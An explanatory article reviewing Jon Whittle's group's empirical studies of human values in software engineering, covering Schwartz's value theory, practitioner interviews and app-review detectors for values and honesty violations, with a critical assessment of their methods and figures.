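# Jon Whittle's empirical studies of human values and their violation in software practice

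## Human values in software engineering up to 2020

Software engineers have long had methods for making programs fast, reliable and secure. Jon Whittle and his colleagues, most of them in Australia, wanted to know whether engineers also have methods for addressing human values such as honesty, equality and privacy. They first counted research papers, then studied organisations that make software, and later examined complaints that users left in app stores.

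Earlier in his career, Whittle led artificial intelligence projects at NASA's Ames Research Center, according to ZDNet's *CSIRO names Jon Whittle as Data61's new boss*. He was a professor at Lancaster University in England and then executive dean of information technology at Monash University in Melbourne. At Monash he led a laboratory called Operationalising Values in Software (OVIS), which dates from 2018, according to Monash University's *OVIS Lab*. In May 2020 Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, named him director of Data61, its data science arm (CSIRO, 2020), and he started that July. He left on 14 November 2025, amid job cuts that Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* describes. In April 2026 CSIRO told staff that it would merge Data61 with manufacturing research, according to CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing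 amalgamation* (2026). Whittle is now a Professorial Fellow in artificial intelligence, according to Melbourne Business School's *Jon Whittle*.

### What counts as a human value

In this research, a human value is something that a person or a society considers important in life. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Whittle co-wrote, gives pleasure, privacy and social justice as examples. Pleasure counts because a value need not be moral.

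*A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* (Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes values from ethics. It treats ethics as the moral expectations that a society has agreed on, whereas a value carries no moral judgement, so wealth is as valid a value as social justice. A team that asks only whether its product is ethical could therefore miss much of what its users care about, such as independence or not looking foolish.

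Business value is different from human values. Value-based software engineering, an older research programme, uses "value" in a largely economic sense. So do many teams that follow agile methods, in which developers build software in short cycles with frequent customer feedback. Many companies also publish values of their own. Whittle and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the consultancy Maitland, which found that 83 companies in London's FTSE 100 index had done so. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company builds. Volkswagen, for example, professed "responsible thinking" while its engineers wrote the software behind the emissions scandal.

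### Schwartz's theory

The researchers took their list of human values from social psychology. Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Schwartz derives ten broad value categories from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting people's bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and surviving as a group. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because a group whose members never restrain their impulses will not hold together for long. Each category has a central goal and contains more specific value items.

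| Value category | Central goal | Some value items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom, choosing own goals |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Capable, ambitious, successful |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority, social power |
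| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Family security, national security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break norms | Politeness, obedient, self-discipline |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout, respect for tradition |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal |
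| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment |

The number of items varies between papers. The core questionnaire in Schwartz (1994), *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, has 56, of which 52 represent the ten categories and four measure a possible eleventh, spirituality. Whittle's group uses a 58-item version that places privacy under self-direction.

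The categories form a circle in roughly the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction, and tradition and conformity sharing one wedge. Neighbours have similar motives. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, and benevolence and universalism both concern the good of others. Categories on opposite sides conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the examples that pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping someone who needs it, and that seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs. The circle can be summarised as two oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation (order and the preservation of the past), and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others. Schwartz (2022) adds that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts at different times rather than in a single act. A designer who has to pick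 one default setting for everybody cannot separate competing values in this way.

The evidence for the circle is broad. By 1994 Schwartz had ratings from 25,863 people in 44 countries, who scored each item as a guiding principle in their lives on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schoolteachers and university students made up 83 of the 97 samples, so the early tests over-represented educated people. Schwartz calls the borders between categories convenient decisions about "where one fuzzy set ends and another begins", and expects items near a border to mix. This evidence concerns what people say matters to them, and nobody had shown that the same scheme sorts software, or papers about software, equally well.

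### The argument for putting values into methods

Whittle and colleagues argue that people who work on making software know how to handle security, performance and business value, but have no systematic way to define what other human values mean in a given project, refine them and track them as the software changes. Researchers in human-computer interaction had worked on values since the late 1980s, notably through value-sensitive design, a set of techniques for identifying what stakeholders value and managing the conflicts. According to the article, nobody had applied those ideas at the level at which software engineers work.

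The article motivates this work with scandals, some of which support it better than others. At Volkswagen the contradiction was deliberate, and a better method for specifying values would hardly have stopped people who meant to deceive. The airline pricing software that raised fares for people fleeing Hurricane Irma is a better example. It followed supply and demand, and apparently nobody had asked what it should do in an evacuation.

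The article proposes adapting the development processes that teams already use, with no need for a new one. Its ideas come from three projects with not-for-profit organisations, each of which produced a working system in nine months. The article describes two of these projects.

The first, Clasp, involved around fifty autistic adults, along with their carers and families, and aimed to develop a device to track anxiety. Many autistic people calm themselves with repetitive movements, such as pulling on a bracelet, which a sensor in the object can record. The team chose relevant values from Schwartz's list and then wrote a "values portrait", a structured description of what each value meant in the project. For example, participants' concern for their reputation became "it won't embarrass me". Participants also wanted to share information about their anxiety safely, so the team avoided the big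 social networks and used Diaspora, which lets people use an invented identity. The team also recorded values in the requirements as reasons. The requirement that users can view and modify their data included a "why": to help them feel in control when reacting to stress.

A third device was the "critical friend", a team member who objected when a design decision threatened an agreed value. In some cases the team changed its decision as a result.

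Patchworks, the other project, illustrates the oppositions between values in Schwartz's model. The team and a local charity designed a device to give homeless people up-to-date information on shelter and health services from stations in public places. The developers wanted novelty, the charity mostly needed a new website, and the homeless participants hoped for trust and respect. The team built the device and found the charity a local web developer. This was a sensible compromise, but it settled the conflict outside the software.

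This work is thin evidence that the approach works. The researchers chose projects whose stakeholders already had clear ideas about their values, which is about the easiest setting they could have picked. They judged their own techniques effective and had no comparison team that worked without them. They call the work exploratory and say that commercial companies remain to be studied. In those companies, a critical friend would have to argue against a deadline or a sales target.

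The claim that methods are missing holds up better, though mainly for the later stages of development. Shahin and colleagues later searched the literature up to 2020 and found 51 proposed solutions for building values into software. Most of them serve the early stages, requirements and design, and only 14 come with tools that automate any of the work. Developers in 2020 therefore had a fair number of techniques for specifying a value but few for testing whether the finished program respected it.

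### Counting 1,350 papers

In *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (2020), Perera, Hussain and colleagues, including Whittle, examined how much attention software engineering researchers had paid to values. They reviewed 1,350 papers published from 2015 to 2018 in four leading venues: the conferences International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE, 559 papers) and ESEC/FSE (512), and the journals IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering (215) and ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology (64).

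In a trial run on 49 papers, seven raters found that they could connect almost any paper to some value. For example, a paper on testing is helpful to testers, and all research adds to wisdom. The team therefore tightened the rule, counting a paper as "directly relevant" only if its main focus was to define, refine, measure or validate a value, or to offer a solution that addresses one. The team also added a category, "holistic view", for papers about values in general.

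In the main study, two raters classified each paper from its title, abstract and keywords. Each abstract had taken about four minutes to classify in the trial. When the two raters disagreed, they met to discuss the paper. If they still disagreed, a third rater joined the discussion, but they never forced a decision.

The raters judged 216 papers (16%) directly relevant and 1,105 (82%) not, and could not agree on the remaining 29. The share of relevant papers showed no significant trend over the four years. Among the papers whose category the raters agreed on, 41% (80 papers) fell under security, 20% under benevolence and 16% under universalism. No papers fell under tradition, stimulation or hedonism. The most common value item was helpful, with 38 papers, followed by privacy and protecting the environment. The raters found no papers for 35 of the 58 value items, including honesty, freedom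 and loyalty.

Perera and colleagues also point out that 88% of the relevant papers appeared at conferences, but conferences published 79% of all the papers. A better comparison is the share of papers that were relevant, which was about 18% at the conferences and 9% in the journals. Part of the difference comes from one small ICSE track on software in society, where 29 of 36 papers were relevant.

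The team reports high agreement between raters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 for relevance, 0.87 for the category and 0.79 for the item. This measure allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. But the team calculated it after the raters had met to settle their differences, so it is weak evidence of how often two people working alone would have agreed. The counts in the 2019 preprint of the same title, by Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, are more informative. Of the 216 relevant papers, the raters agreed on the category for 195 and on the specific item for only 115.

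That matters for the most quoted result, that 35 items had no papers. The study reports an average of two papers per item, which matches 115 papers spread over 58 items, so the other 101 relevant papers seem to be missing from the item counts. Some of them dealt with values in general and belong to no item. Others may well have concerned one of the "empty" values, but the raters could not settle on which value. The overall figure of 16% is not affected.

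Security dominates partly because software engineers understand the word differently from Schwartz. In his theory it means safety and stability in society and in one's own life, while software engineers think of attackers and passwords. The raters, most of them software engineers, classified 12 privacy papers under security, although Schwartz's scheme puts privacy under self-direction. According to the preprint, if the raters had followed the scheme strictly, security would have shrunk from 80 papers to 55 and self-direction would have grown from 6 to 21, which would still have left security as the largest category.

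The study also relied on abstracts, which Perera and colleagues themselves call sub-optimal. An abstract has room for little beyond the main contribution. A paper on a hospital scheduling tool might discuss fairness between patients for five pages without mentioning it in the abstract, and the raters would have missed it. Raters could also credit a paper with a value that its abstract doesn't directly support. One of the study's examples of "protecting the environment" is a paper on the energy efficiency of mobile apps, whose abstract gives limited battery power as the motive. Connecting that motive to the environment takes a step of indirect reasoning, which the rule was supposed to exclude.

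There is also no agreed figure to compare with the 16%. The authors acknowledge that a paper on a new technique for analysing code need not cover social justice, but they argue that the share should still be higher because so many values received no attention. That argument relies on the less reliable item counts. They also excluded specialist venues, including those for requirements engineering and human-computer interaction, where work on values is more likely to appear. The safest reading is that a minority of research in the field's most prominent venues dealt with values, and that a large part of that research concerned security and privacy.

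Papers are an indirect guide to software, since a company may take great care over values that no researcher has written about, or ignore values that are often studied. In the preprint, the group had already announced case studies in software organisations to find out whether research on values had made any difference to practice. In 2020 it began to publish interview studies of what practitioners do about values in their daily work. To learn what users experience when an app goes against something they value, the researchers turned to app reviews.

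## How practitioners handle values in software organisations, 2020 to 2025

Whittle's group began its field research in two organisations that each had a strong framework of written values. For *Human Values in Software Engineering*, Hussain, Perera and colleagues (2021) interviewed 31 practitioners there about how they thought about human values, what they did to address them in software and what made this hard. They found evidence that an organisation's culture contributes significantly to how its staff address values. The study first appeared in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering in 2020, according to Monash University's *Publications*, and the team presented it at a conference in 2021.

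The finding is plausible, but two organisations are too few to separate the effect of culture from that of other differences, such as size or type of customer. Both also had strong written values, so comparing them cannot show whether written values help. Interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from their daily practice.

### A year with one IT unit

Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021) studied daily work more closely in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, working for twelve months with the IT unit of a large public organisation. The unit had about 500 staff and built software mainly for its parent organisation. It had spent three years moving to the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), a method for coordinating many software teams that work in short cycles. The researchers do not name the unit, so it is unclear whether it was part of the earlier study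 of two organisations.

SAFe's own "core values" are alignment, built-in quality, transparency and program execution. The documentation for version 4.6, then current, defines value as "the economic worth of the capability to the business and the customer". One of the unit's release train engineers, who keep the teams working to a common schedule, called the framework "soulless". Hussain and colleagues chose the unit because it had five written values in a "Cultural Handbook" and was keen to take part.

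The researchers sat in on daily stand-ups (short team meetings about the day's work), preparatory meetings and four large planning meetings, where SAFe teams agree their work for the next few months. The planning meetings lasted two days each, and the researchers watched about 45 hours of them. At one, 25 teams of about ten people planned together. People mostly discussed what the software should do, which teams depended on which, delivery dates and project status. Nobody seems to have discussed human values as such, though ideas like accessibility and reliability occasionally appeared on the planning boards.

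This is the best evidence in the study, because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own behaviour. It has an innocent explanation, at least in part. Planning meetings exist to coordinate delivery, and Hussain and colleagues say that organisations like this one discuss values mainly when they select projects and set early requirements. The researchers did not observe those discussions. But if a value was not in the requirements by the planning meeting, little prompted the teams to think of it afterwards.

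Hussain and colleagues also interviewed 16 people for 30 to 45 minutes each. Most were analysts, managers or specialists in organisational change, with an average of 16 years in the industry. Only one was a developer, and none had the title of product owner or tester, although several of the proposals below would give people in those roles extra work.

The researchers used thematic analysis to find patterns in the interviews. In this method, an analyst attaches a short label, or code, to each passage that bears on the research question, then merges similar codes and groups them under broader themes. For example, one interviewee said "Just add the value to the [user] story." The researchers coded this as adding values to user stories and grouped it with other changes to existing artefacts (the documents and other things a team produces) under the theme "artefacts". The lead researcher drafted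 five themes after listening to all the recordings. Four people tried them on one transcript, compared their results in a half-day workshop, and then coded four interviews each. They dropped one draft theme, tools, for lack of evidence and added culture because it kept coming up. Weekly meetings helped to keep the coding consistent, but after the trial only one person coded each interview, so the results depend a good deal on individual judgement.

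The interview questions matter more than the coding. SAFe does not mention human values, so the researchers could not study how teams use it to address them, and instead asked where in SAFe values could go. They had also sent the interviewees reading on Schwartz's theory beforehand, and the interviewees' employer had its own written values. People asked where values might fit in these circumstances will probably think of somewhere. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have exaggerated the role of values or given socially acceptable answers. The interviews are therefore better as a source of ideas than as evidence of what the unit did.

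### Five places to add values

The ideas fall into five groups. "Ceremonies" is SAFe's word for regular meetings.

| Place | Changes to what teams already have | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | User stories, epics (large pieces of work), personas (fictional typical users), maps of a user's experience | Checklists, legal requirements, corporate directives |
| Roles | Product owner, business owner, release train engineer | Values champion, promoter, mentor, translator and officer |
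| Ceremonies | Planning, stand-ups, kick-off meetings, reviews of past work | Meetings solely about values |
| Practices | Testing with users | None |
| Culture | None | Hiring for shared values, fuller induction, leaders as role models, collective responsibility |

User stories were the most popular place to record values, favoured by 11 of the 16 interviewees. (The article prints this as 73%, but 11 of 16 is 69%.) A user story is a short statement of what a user wants to do and why, usually in the form "I want this, so that I can achieve that". Developers work directly from user stories, so a delivery lead thought values written there would get built.

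One analyst gave the example of a user who wants to share the system with trusted advisers "so that I feel empowered". She explained that to write such a user story, the team asks what the user ultimately gains when the function works, and states that as the value. A developer could satisfy the first half of the story with a button that gives an adviser full access to the account. But if the adviser could then change the settings and lock the user out, the user would not be empowered. Stating the value therefore gives the team a reason to ask who controls the access and how the user can withdraw it.

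The example leaves somebody to turn "empowered" into conditions that a tester can check. It closely resembles the "why" that the Clasp team had written into its requirements years earlier. The broader conclusion, that teams can adapt the processes they have, is also familiar, since Whittle and colleagues argued for it in 2019. The interviewees' agreement is encouraging, but the questions they answered presupposed this approach, and the unit had not acted on it. Hussain and colleagues describe the user stories as a lost opportunity because people could see how to add values to them but had not done so.

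Some interviewees wanted a person to speak up for values. They suggested a "translator" who could explain users' values in terms that developers could act on, though one developer said that people with the necessary mix of skills were "unicorns". Hussain and colleagues accept that creating five new roles may be impractical and say that a product owner, who decides what a team builds first, could do these jobs instead. That would be cheaper, but they also describe the product owner as responsible for maximising the product's profit, so the same person would have to argue both sides whenever upholding a value cost money.

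The unit already had one role of this kind, a privacy officer, with whom projects had to discuss what data they collected and where they stored it. Corporate directives also covered privacy and security. The unit therefore had working procedures only for these two values, which also dominate the research literature. Law probably explains much of this. Companies can be fined for breaking Europe's data protection regulation, but they face no comparable fine for software that is condescending to its users. One manager said that companies invest heavily in complying with the regulation because they fear fines, and another interviewee thought that directives would force people to take other values into account.

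An analyst proposed adding a question to the daily stand-up about how the day's work upheld a value. A developer objected that this would be "too much overhead" and that people would ignore it. He wanted values included in planning meetings and feature descriptions, but objected to raising them every day. One developer's opinion is limited evidence, but he was the only interviewee with that title, and developers would have to answer the question every morning.

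Testing received the least attention, and nobody proposed a new practice for it. Interviewees said the unit could extend its existing user tests by asking users whether the software met their expectations about values. That leaves open how to ask and what result would count as a failure, and the research literature has a similar gap.

Hussain and colleagues report no trial of these proposals. They acknowledge that changing a culture can take a lot of money and goodwill, but they give no estimates. A leader at the unit liked the findings, but that does not mean the unit adopted them. A useful next step would have been to let a few of the 25 teams write values into their user stories for one planning period and then compare their software with the other teams' software.

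### A dashboard for values

A tool could do some of the reminding, which might reduce the overhead the developer complained about. In *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development*, Nurwidyantoro, Hussain and colleagues (2021) mocked up a dashboard and showed it to 15 practitioners. The dashboard drew on issues, which are entries where a project's developers and users report faults and discuss changes. An issue might contain a request to make an app more inclusive without anyone on the team thinking of that as a value.

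The researchers labelled a few issues from an open-source project by hand and built three static web pages. The first charted how many issues involved each value, which they thought a project manager might use. The second listed the issues with their values, for developers and testers. The third arranged the issues by date. The practitioners considered requirements documents and issue discussions the best sources for such a tool, and they wanted to be able to set which values had priority in a project. They mostly recognised the values that software engineers already work with, such as security and privacy, and had trouble seeing what a value like achievement meant for software.

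The team later built a working version that labels issues automatically and interviewed ten other practitioners about it. The practitioners thought it could draw attention to values and help them decide which issues to tackle first, but expected that badly written issues would cause labelling errors and that some companies would not want it. Both rounds measured opinion, so it remains unknown whether a team with the dashboard would fix different problems from a team without it. Such a dashboard also shows only the values that someone has raised in an issue, and many users of ordinary apps never write one.

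### What farmers and app makers said

Writing a value into a user story helps only if the practitioner knows what users value. For *Human Values in Mobile App Development*, Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners involved in agriculture apps in Bangladesh and held four focus groups with 20 women farmers who use such apps. The interviews began in December 2019. A five-page version, *Strategies to Embed Human Values in Mobile Apps* (Shams, Shahin and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering more than five years later.

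The two groups named 22 values they expected the apps to reflect. By the researchers' count, the apps respected 15 of these, such as independence, and neglected seven, such as privacy. These totals are uncertain because a value counted as respected if a single interviewee or focus group thought so and nobody disagreed. Accuracy, for example, counted as respected because one developer said farmers had found the information 90% accurate.

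The practitioners were an unreliable guide to what their users would say. Self-respect, social recognition, capability and wealth each came up in three of the four focus groups with farmers, but no practitioner mentioned any of them. One group of farmers said that since they had started using the apps, "Even our in-laws do not make any decision without our opinions." Three practitioners worried about privacy, which no focus group raised. The farmers may not have minded what happened to their data, or they may not have known what the apps collected.

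The study produced 14 strategies, which Shams and colleagues sort into four groups:

- **Functions:** add features that meet farmers' values or let farmers express them, keep the content concise and specific, and update it regularly.
- **Awareness:** teach developers about values and society, and change the attitudes of both developers and farmers.
- **Working practices:** use human-centred methods to find out users' values, decide which values come first, narrow the gap between farmers and developers, suit apps to users' literacy, respect local culture, involve users at every step, and collect feedback in person.
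- **Team structure:** appoint a person or team for values, or give existing staff more responsibility for them.

Eight of the 14 came only from practitioners, including the training in values and the dedicated person. The farmers supported the other six. They asked for videos of crop diseases, advice on storing a harvest until prices rose, and visits from the people who made the apps, but none asked for a new role. As in the SAFe unit, some practitioners wanted a values specialist and others thought existing staff should do the work.

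Shams and colleagues sent the strategies back to the 13 practitioners for checking, but not to the farmers. Nine practitioners replied, and they agreed with most of the strategies. The farmers were also an unusual group, because the charity Oxfam had picked them from 200 women whom local organisations had trained to use smartphones and agriculture apps. A farmer who had given up on an app might have had more to say about its faults. As with SAFe, nobody built the strategies into an app to see whether they helped.

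### Whether written values make a difference

The SAFe researchers asked their interviewees whether the unit's software reflected the five values in the Cultural Handbook. Unfortunately, their article gives no count of the answers, though this question came closest to testing whether written values influence a product. One analyst described rewriting the organisation's statements about trust in language that developers could understand. Two other research teams, neither connected with Whittle's, asked employees of technology companies about their employers' professed values and got very different answers.

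Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren Tengberg (2018), in *Misaligned Values in Software Engineering Organizations*, interviewed 14 people, from engineers to heads of business units, in four software organisations in Sweden. Most said that staff and managers rarely discussed the values that should guide their behaviour. When the human resources department started such a discussion, several thought the resulting core values were too general to have much influence. One said that three words meant to cover more than 10,000 employees would end up so vague that they "mean absolutely nothing". Some thought the core values existed mainly for the company's public image.

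By contrast, most of the 30 people interviewed at five UK technology firms knew their company's values and described them as central to their work. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), a study from the universities of Oxford, Birmingham and Wake Forest, draws on these interviews, held between June 2021 and March 2022. The findings surprised the lead researcher, who had previously found that professionals knew little about their own ethical codes. Interviewees described colleagues who stopped their own work to help someone, and said they felt free to question decisions because the company said it welcomed this. Only two clearly dissented. A company founder called values "corporatey things", and a recent graduate dismissed them as "corporate garb" with little underneath.

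Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Lenberg and colleagues began by asking what a satisfying day looked like and what behaviour helped or harmed the organisation, and turned to values only in follow-up questions. Maile and colleagues asked people to list their company's values and discuss them, which makes it easy for loyal employees to praise the company. They also recruited firms through human resources staff and senior directors, and a firm with cynical employees had good reason to decline. Several interviewees said that people whose own values did not fit tended to leave, so interviews with current staff may have missed many of the sceptics.

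Still, the two sets of interviews are compatible. The UK employees valued statements that they saw colleagues act on, and the graduate complained that nobody acted on them. The Swedish interviewees were mostly describing slogans with no visible connection to anyone's conduct. Lenberg and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 184 people in seven organisations, and found that organisations had more trust, fewer conflicts and better performance where different groups of staff held similar values. This is a correlation across a handful of organisations, and success may make it easier for people to agree, but it suggests that the values staff actually share matter more than the wording of a statement.

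That would fit the two-organisation study's finding about culture, except that the values in the Swedish and UK interviews mostly concern how employees treat each other and make decisions. Neither group of researchers examined the companies' products, and a team can live up to its company's commitment to teamwork while building an app that passes on its users' data without asking.

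## Values violations in app reviews, 2020 to 2025

Few users of ordinary apps join developers' issue discussions, but many leave reviews in app stores. Whittle's group searched these reviews for values violations, meaning cases in which a user perceives that software goes against something they value. Shams and colleagues began in 2020 by reading 1,522 reviews of 29 Bangladeshi agriculture apps. Popular apps can receive thousands of reviews a day, too many to read, so the group then wrote a program to label them.

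### How the first detector works

In *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (2021), Obie, Hussain and colleagues, including Whittle, built a detector, a program that labels whether a review contains a values violation. They collected the latest 2,000 Google Play reviews for each of eleven apps, including TikTok, Minecraft and Tripadvisor, and all 607 available reviews of a twelfth, the parking app Cellopark. After they dropped reviews of fewer than three words, 22,119 remained.

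The detector relies on a dictionary of keywords. For 50 of the 58 value items in Schwartz's theory, two of the researchers listed synonyms and antonyms. They first tried WordNet, a lexical database, but it offered "chair" as a synonym for "moderate", so they turned to an online thesaurus and a dictionary. They left out eight items, including protecting the environment and honouring parents and elders, because they found no single words that could stand for them. The detector therefore cannot find violations of those values. For each review, it works as follows:

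1. It corrects the spelling, removes common words such as "this" and "is", and cuts the remaining words down to their stems.
2. For each value, it divides the number of words that match that value's keywords by the total number of words. The value passes if the result is at least 5%.
3. It computes a sentiment score for the whole review, from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). If the score is below 0.05, which covers negative and neutral reviews, every value that passed step 2 counts as violated.

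The third step is necessary because the dictionary mixes synonyms and antonyms. "Honest" and "fraud" both point to honesty, so a match shows only that the review may concern that value, and the detector must use tone to determine whether the user is complaining. But it scores the tone of the whole review, so it could miss a passing complaint about location tracking in an otherwise positive review.

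A single keyword is enough to assign a value to most reviews, although Obie and colleagues introduced the 5% threshold to prevent this. If a ten-word review contains one keyword, such as "rude" for politeness, the result is 10%. A single keyword falls below the threshold only in reviews longer than 20 words, and the detector apparently counts words after removing common ones, so the review as the user wrote it would have to be longer still. Most reviews are much shorter. The 5.9 million Google Play reviews that Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024) collected for *The Best Ends by the Best Means* averaged about 5.5 words. They also found that reviews raising ethical concerns tend to be longer than others, so the threshold requires more keywords in the reviews most likely to contain a serious complaint.

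Two researchers labelled 709 reviews by hand to check the detector. Its precision was 0.69, meaning 69% of its positive labels were correct, and its recall was 0.83, meaning it found 83% of the real cases. These results are respectable for a word list. However, the researchers divided the reviews between them and each checked only a sample of the other's labels, so most of the labels used to test the detector are one person's judgement.

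### What the detector found

Obie and colleagues report violations in 5,851 reviews, or 26.5% of the total. Benevolence accounted for 35.3% of the violations, self-direction for 25.6%, and conformity, the least common, for 0.56%. Violations of conformity were harder to detect because the dictionary lacked one of the value's few items, honouring parents and elders.

The 26.5% is probably too high. The study uses 5,851 as both the number of violations and the number of reviews that contain one, although the detector can assign several values to the same review. The counts for the separate values add up to the category totals, which add up to 5,851, so it must be the number of violations. The number of reviews is lower unless every flagged review had exactly one violation, which is unlikely. Tjikhoeri and colleagues report that, in the Bangladeshi reviews that Shams and colleagues read, reviews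 with several violations were more common than reviews with one.

If the detector's error rates on the 709 reviews hold for the rest, about 4,040 of its 5,851 labels are correct (5,851 × 0.69). Those would be 83% of the real violations, making the total about 4,860, or 22% of the reviews. This correction still treats each violation as a separate review, so the true share may well be lower.

Violation rates differ widely between apps. PayByPhone, a parking app, had 779 violations in 2,000 reviews, while the fitness app TrainingPeaks had 135 in the same number. Cellopark, the other parking app, had 237 in 607 reviews, which matches PayByPhone's rate of 39 per 100. This match suggests that the detector picks up something real about parking apps, but it could simply be anger, since these apps take people's money and users may be fined when they fail. Obie and colleagues did not adjust for star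 ratings, so it is unclear how much information the detector adds to the ratings.

They also looked at likes, which users give to reviews they find helpful. Reviews with violations of self-direction and benevolence received the most likes, but these were also the two largest groups, and the comparison seems to use total likes. They also linked violations to app features, for example connecting complaints about responsibility in the planning app Any.do with setting reminders. A developer could act on that more easily than on a percentage for the whole app.

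### Is a broken app a values violation?

Three value items accounted for 57% of all violations: helpful (1,667), pleasure (876) and curiosity (792). In the study's examples, a complaint that it was "frustrating" when a reminder failed to appear counted as a violation of pleasure, and being unable to "find" out how to delete notes counted as a violation of curiosity. "Helpful" includes ordinary complaints that an app does not work. It makes up four-fifths of the benevolence category, so the finding that benevolence is the most often violated category largely means that users found apps unhelpful.

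Some of the rarer labels are wrong. When a Minecraft player reported a bug after he and his cousin "tamed" some parrots, the detector recorded a violation of obedience. It recorded a violation of loyalty when a customer who had been "loyal" for 30 years was thinking of leaving. The study has only two cases of obedience and four of loyalty, so a single mistake makes up a large part of either count.

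Value-sensitive design emphasises values with ethical import, but Obie and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing to researchers who want software engineering to study all human values, partly to understand how the values depend on each other. Whittle and colleagues had also taken this broader view, which makes it reasonable to count pleasure. One of the examples supports it. A disabled driver wrote that a parking app found no spaces at a hospital and that he could not walk a long way to pay for a ticket. The malfunction also took away some of his independence.

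The answer justifies including non-moral values, but it doesn't distinguish a values violation from a software fault. Nearly any fault frustrates somebody. If that frustration is enough to violate the value of pleasure, developers learn little from the results that they couldn't learn from a bug report. The check on 709 reviews cannot settle whether violations differ from faults, because the researchers who labelled the reviews used the same broad definition.

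### Honesty

The group's next detector dealt with a single value, honesty. This was a good choice because most people would agree that deceptive software is a problem. For *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps* (2022), Obie, Shahin and colleagues combined the earlier reviews with a public collection, for a total of 236,660 reviews of 713 apps. They kept the 4,885 that contained at least one of 48 keywords related to honesty and checked these by hand over eight weeks. Only 401 were complaints about dishonesty, so about 92% of the keyword matches were false, which is a strong argument against relying on keywords alone. The filter will also have missed complaints that used none of the 48 words.

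The researchers sorted the 401 reviews into ten categories. A review can belong to more than one.

| Category | Reviews | Example of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair fees | 106 | The app charged the car rate for a bike |
| Cheating systems | 93 | The dice in a board game seem rigged |
| No service | 64 | The user paid for parking in the app and still got a fine |
| False advertisements | 55 | A "free" app is nearly useless after a seven-day trial |
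| Unfair cancellation and refund policies | 48 | Users can subscribe in the app but must cancel on a website |
| Delusive subscriptions | 33 | Tapping "enable notifications" starts a paid plan |
| Fraudulent-looking apps | 29 | The user calls the app a fraud without giving a reason |
| Inaccurate information | 15 | The "recent" list puts the wrong parking place first |
| Impersonation | 9 | Stickers make an app look approved by the city council |
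| Deletion of reviews | 6 | The developer removed a negative review |

This list is more useful than the first study's totals because several categories suggest what to change. The authors propose, for example, that app stores require at least two confirmation steps before a purchase or subscription, and a reminder before a free trial ends. Such complaints are sometimes justified. After an investigation by Australia's consumer regulator, the online education company Shaw Academy had to refund about $50,000 to users it had charged even though they had cancelled during a free trial.

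The authors caution, however, that the reviews record only what users believed. Cheating is the clearest case. Many players were sure that the dice in a Monopoly game were rigged, but a run of bad luck looks much the same to the person losing. One player wondered whether they were all "suffering from mass hysteria". The authors suggest auditing such games as regulators audit casinos, which, unlike collecting more reviews, would show whether the dice are rigged.

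To automate the labelling, Obie and colleagues turned each review into a list of 768 numbers with BERT, a 2018 language model that represents words in context. They then trained five standard machine-learning models on the 401 violations and an equal number of false keyword matches. The best was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. It had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.89. *Automated detection, categorisation and developers’ experience with the violations of honesty* (Obie, Du and colleagues, 2023) added two more models, and a deep neural network reached an F1 score of 0.92, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93.

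These scores overstate the models' performance in practice, because half of the test reviews were violations, compared with 8% of real keyword matches. The 2022 study reports an F1 score 262 times that of random guessing, but it calculates the random score for all 236,660 reviews and the model's score on the balanced set. Random guessing on the balanced set would score about 0.5, so the model's score was less than twice as high.

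In the 2023 study's more realistic test, the neural network correctly classified only 77% of 401 further reviews without violations. It confused technical faults with inaccurate information, and complaints about too many advertisements with complaints about false ones. If it performed like this on all 4,885 keyword matches, it would find about 374 of the 401 real violations and raise about 1,040 false alarms, so roughly one in four of its positive labels would be correct. It could still save a developer a lot of reading, but somebody would have to check the results.

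Obie and colleagues also compare honesty violations across types of app. Games had the most (29%), followed by vehicle apps (22%) and finance apps (13%), and medical apps had almost none. They suggest competition between games and stricter regulation of medical apps as explanations. But the figures aren't adjusted for how many reviews each type had. The reviews from the first study alone included 4,000 for two games and about 2,600 for two parking apps, so the ranking may mostly reflect which apps the researchers sampled.

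### What developers say about dishonest apps

For the 2023 study, the group also interviewed three app developers and surveyed 70 more through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They had worked on mobile apps for an average of 2.6 years. About three-quarters said users at least sometimes complained about inaccurate information in their apps.

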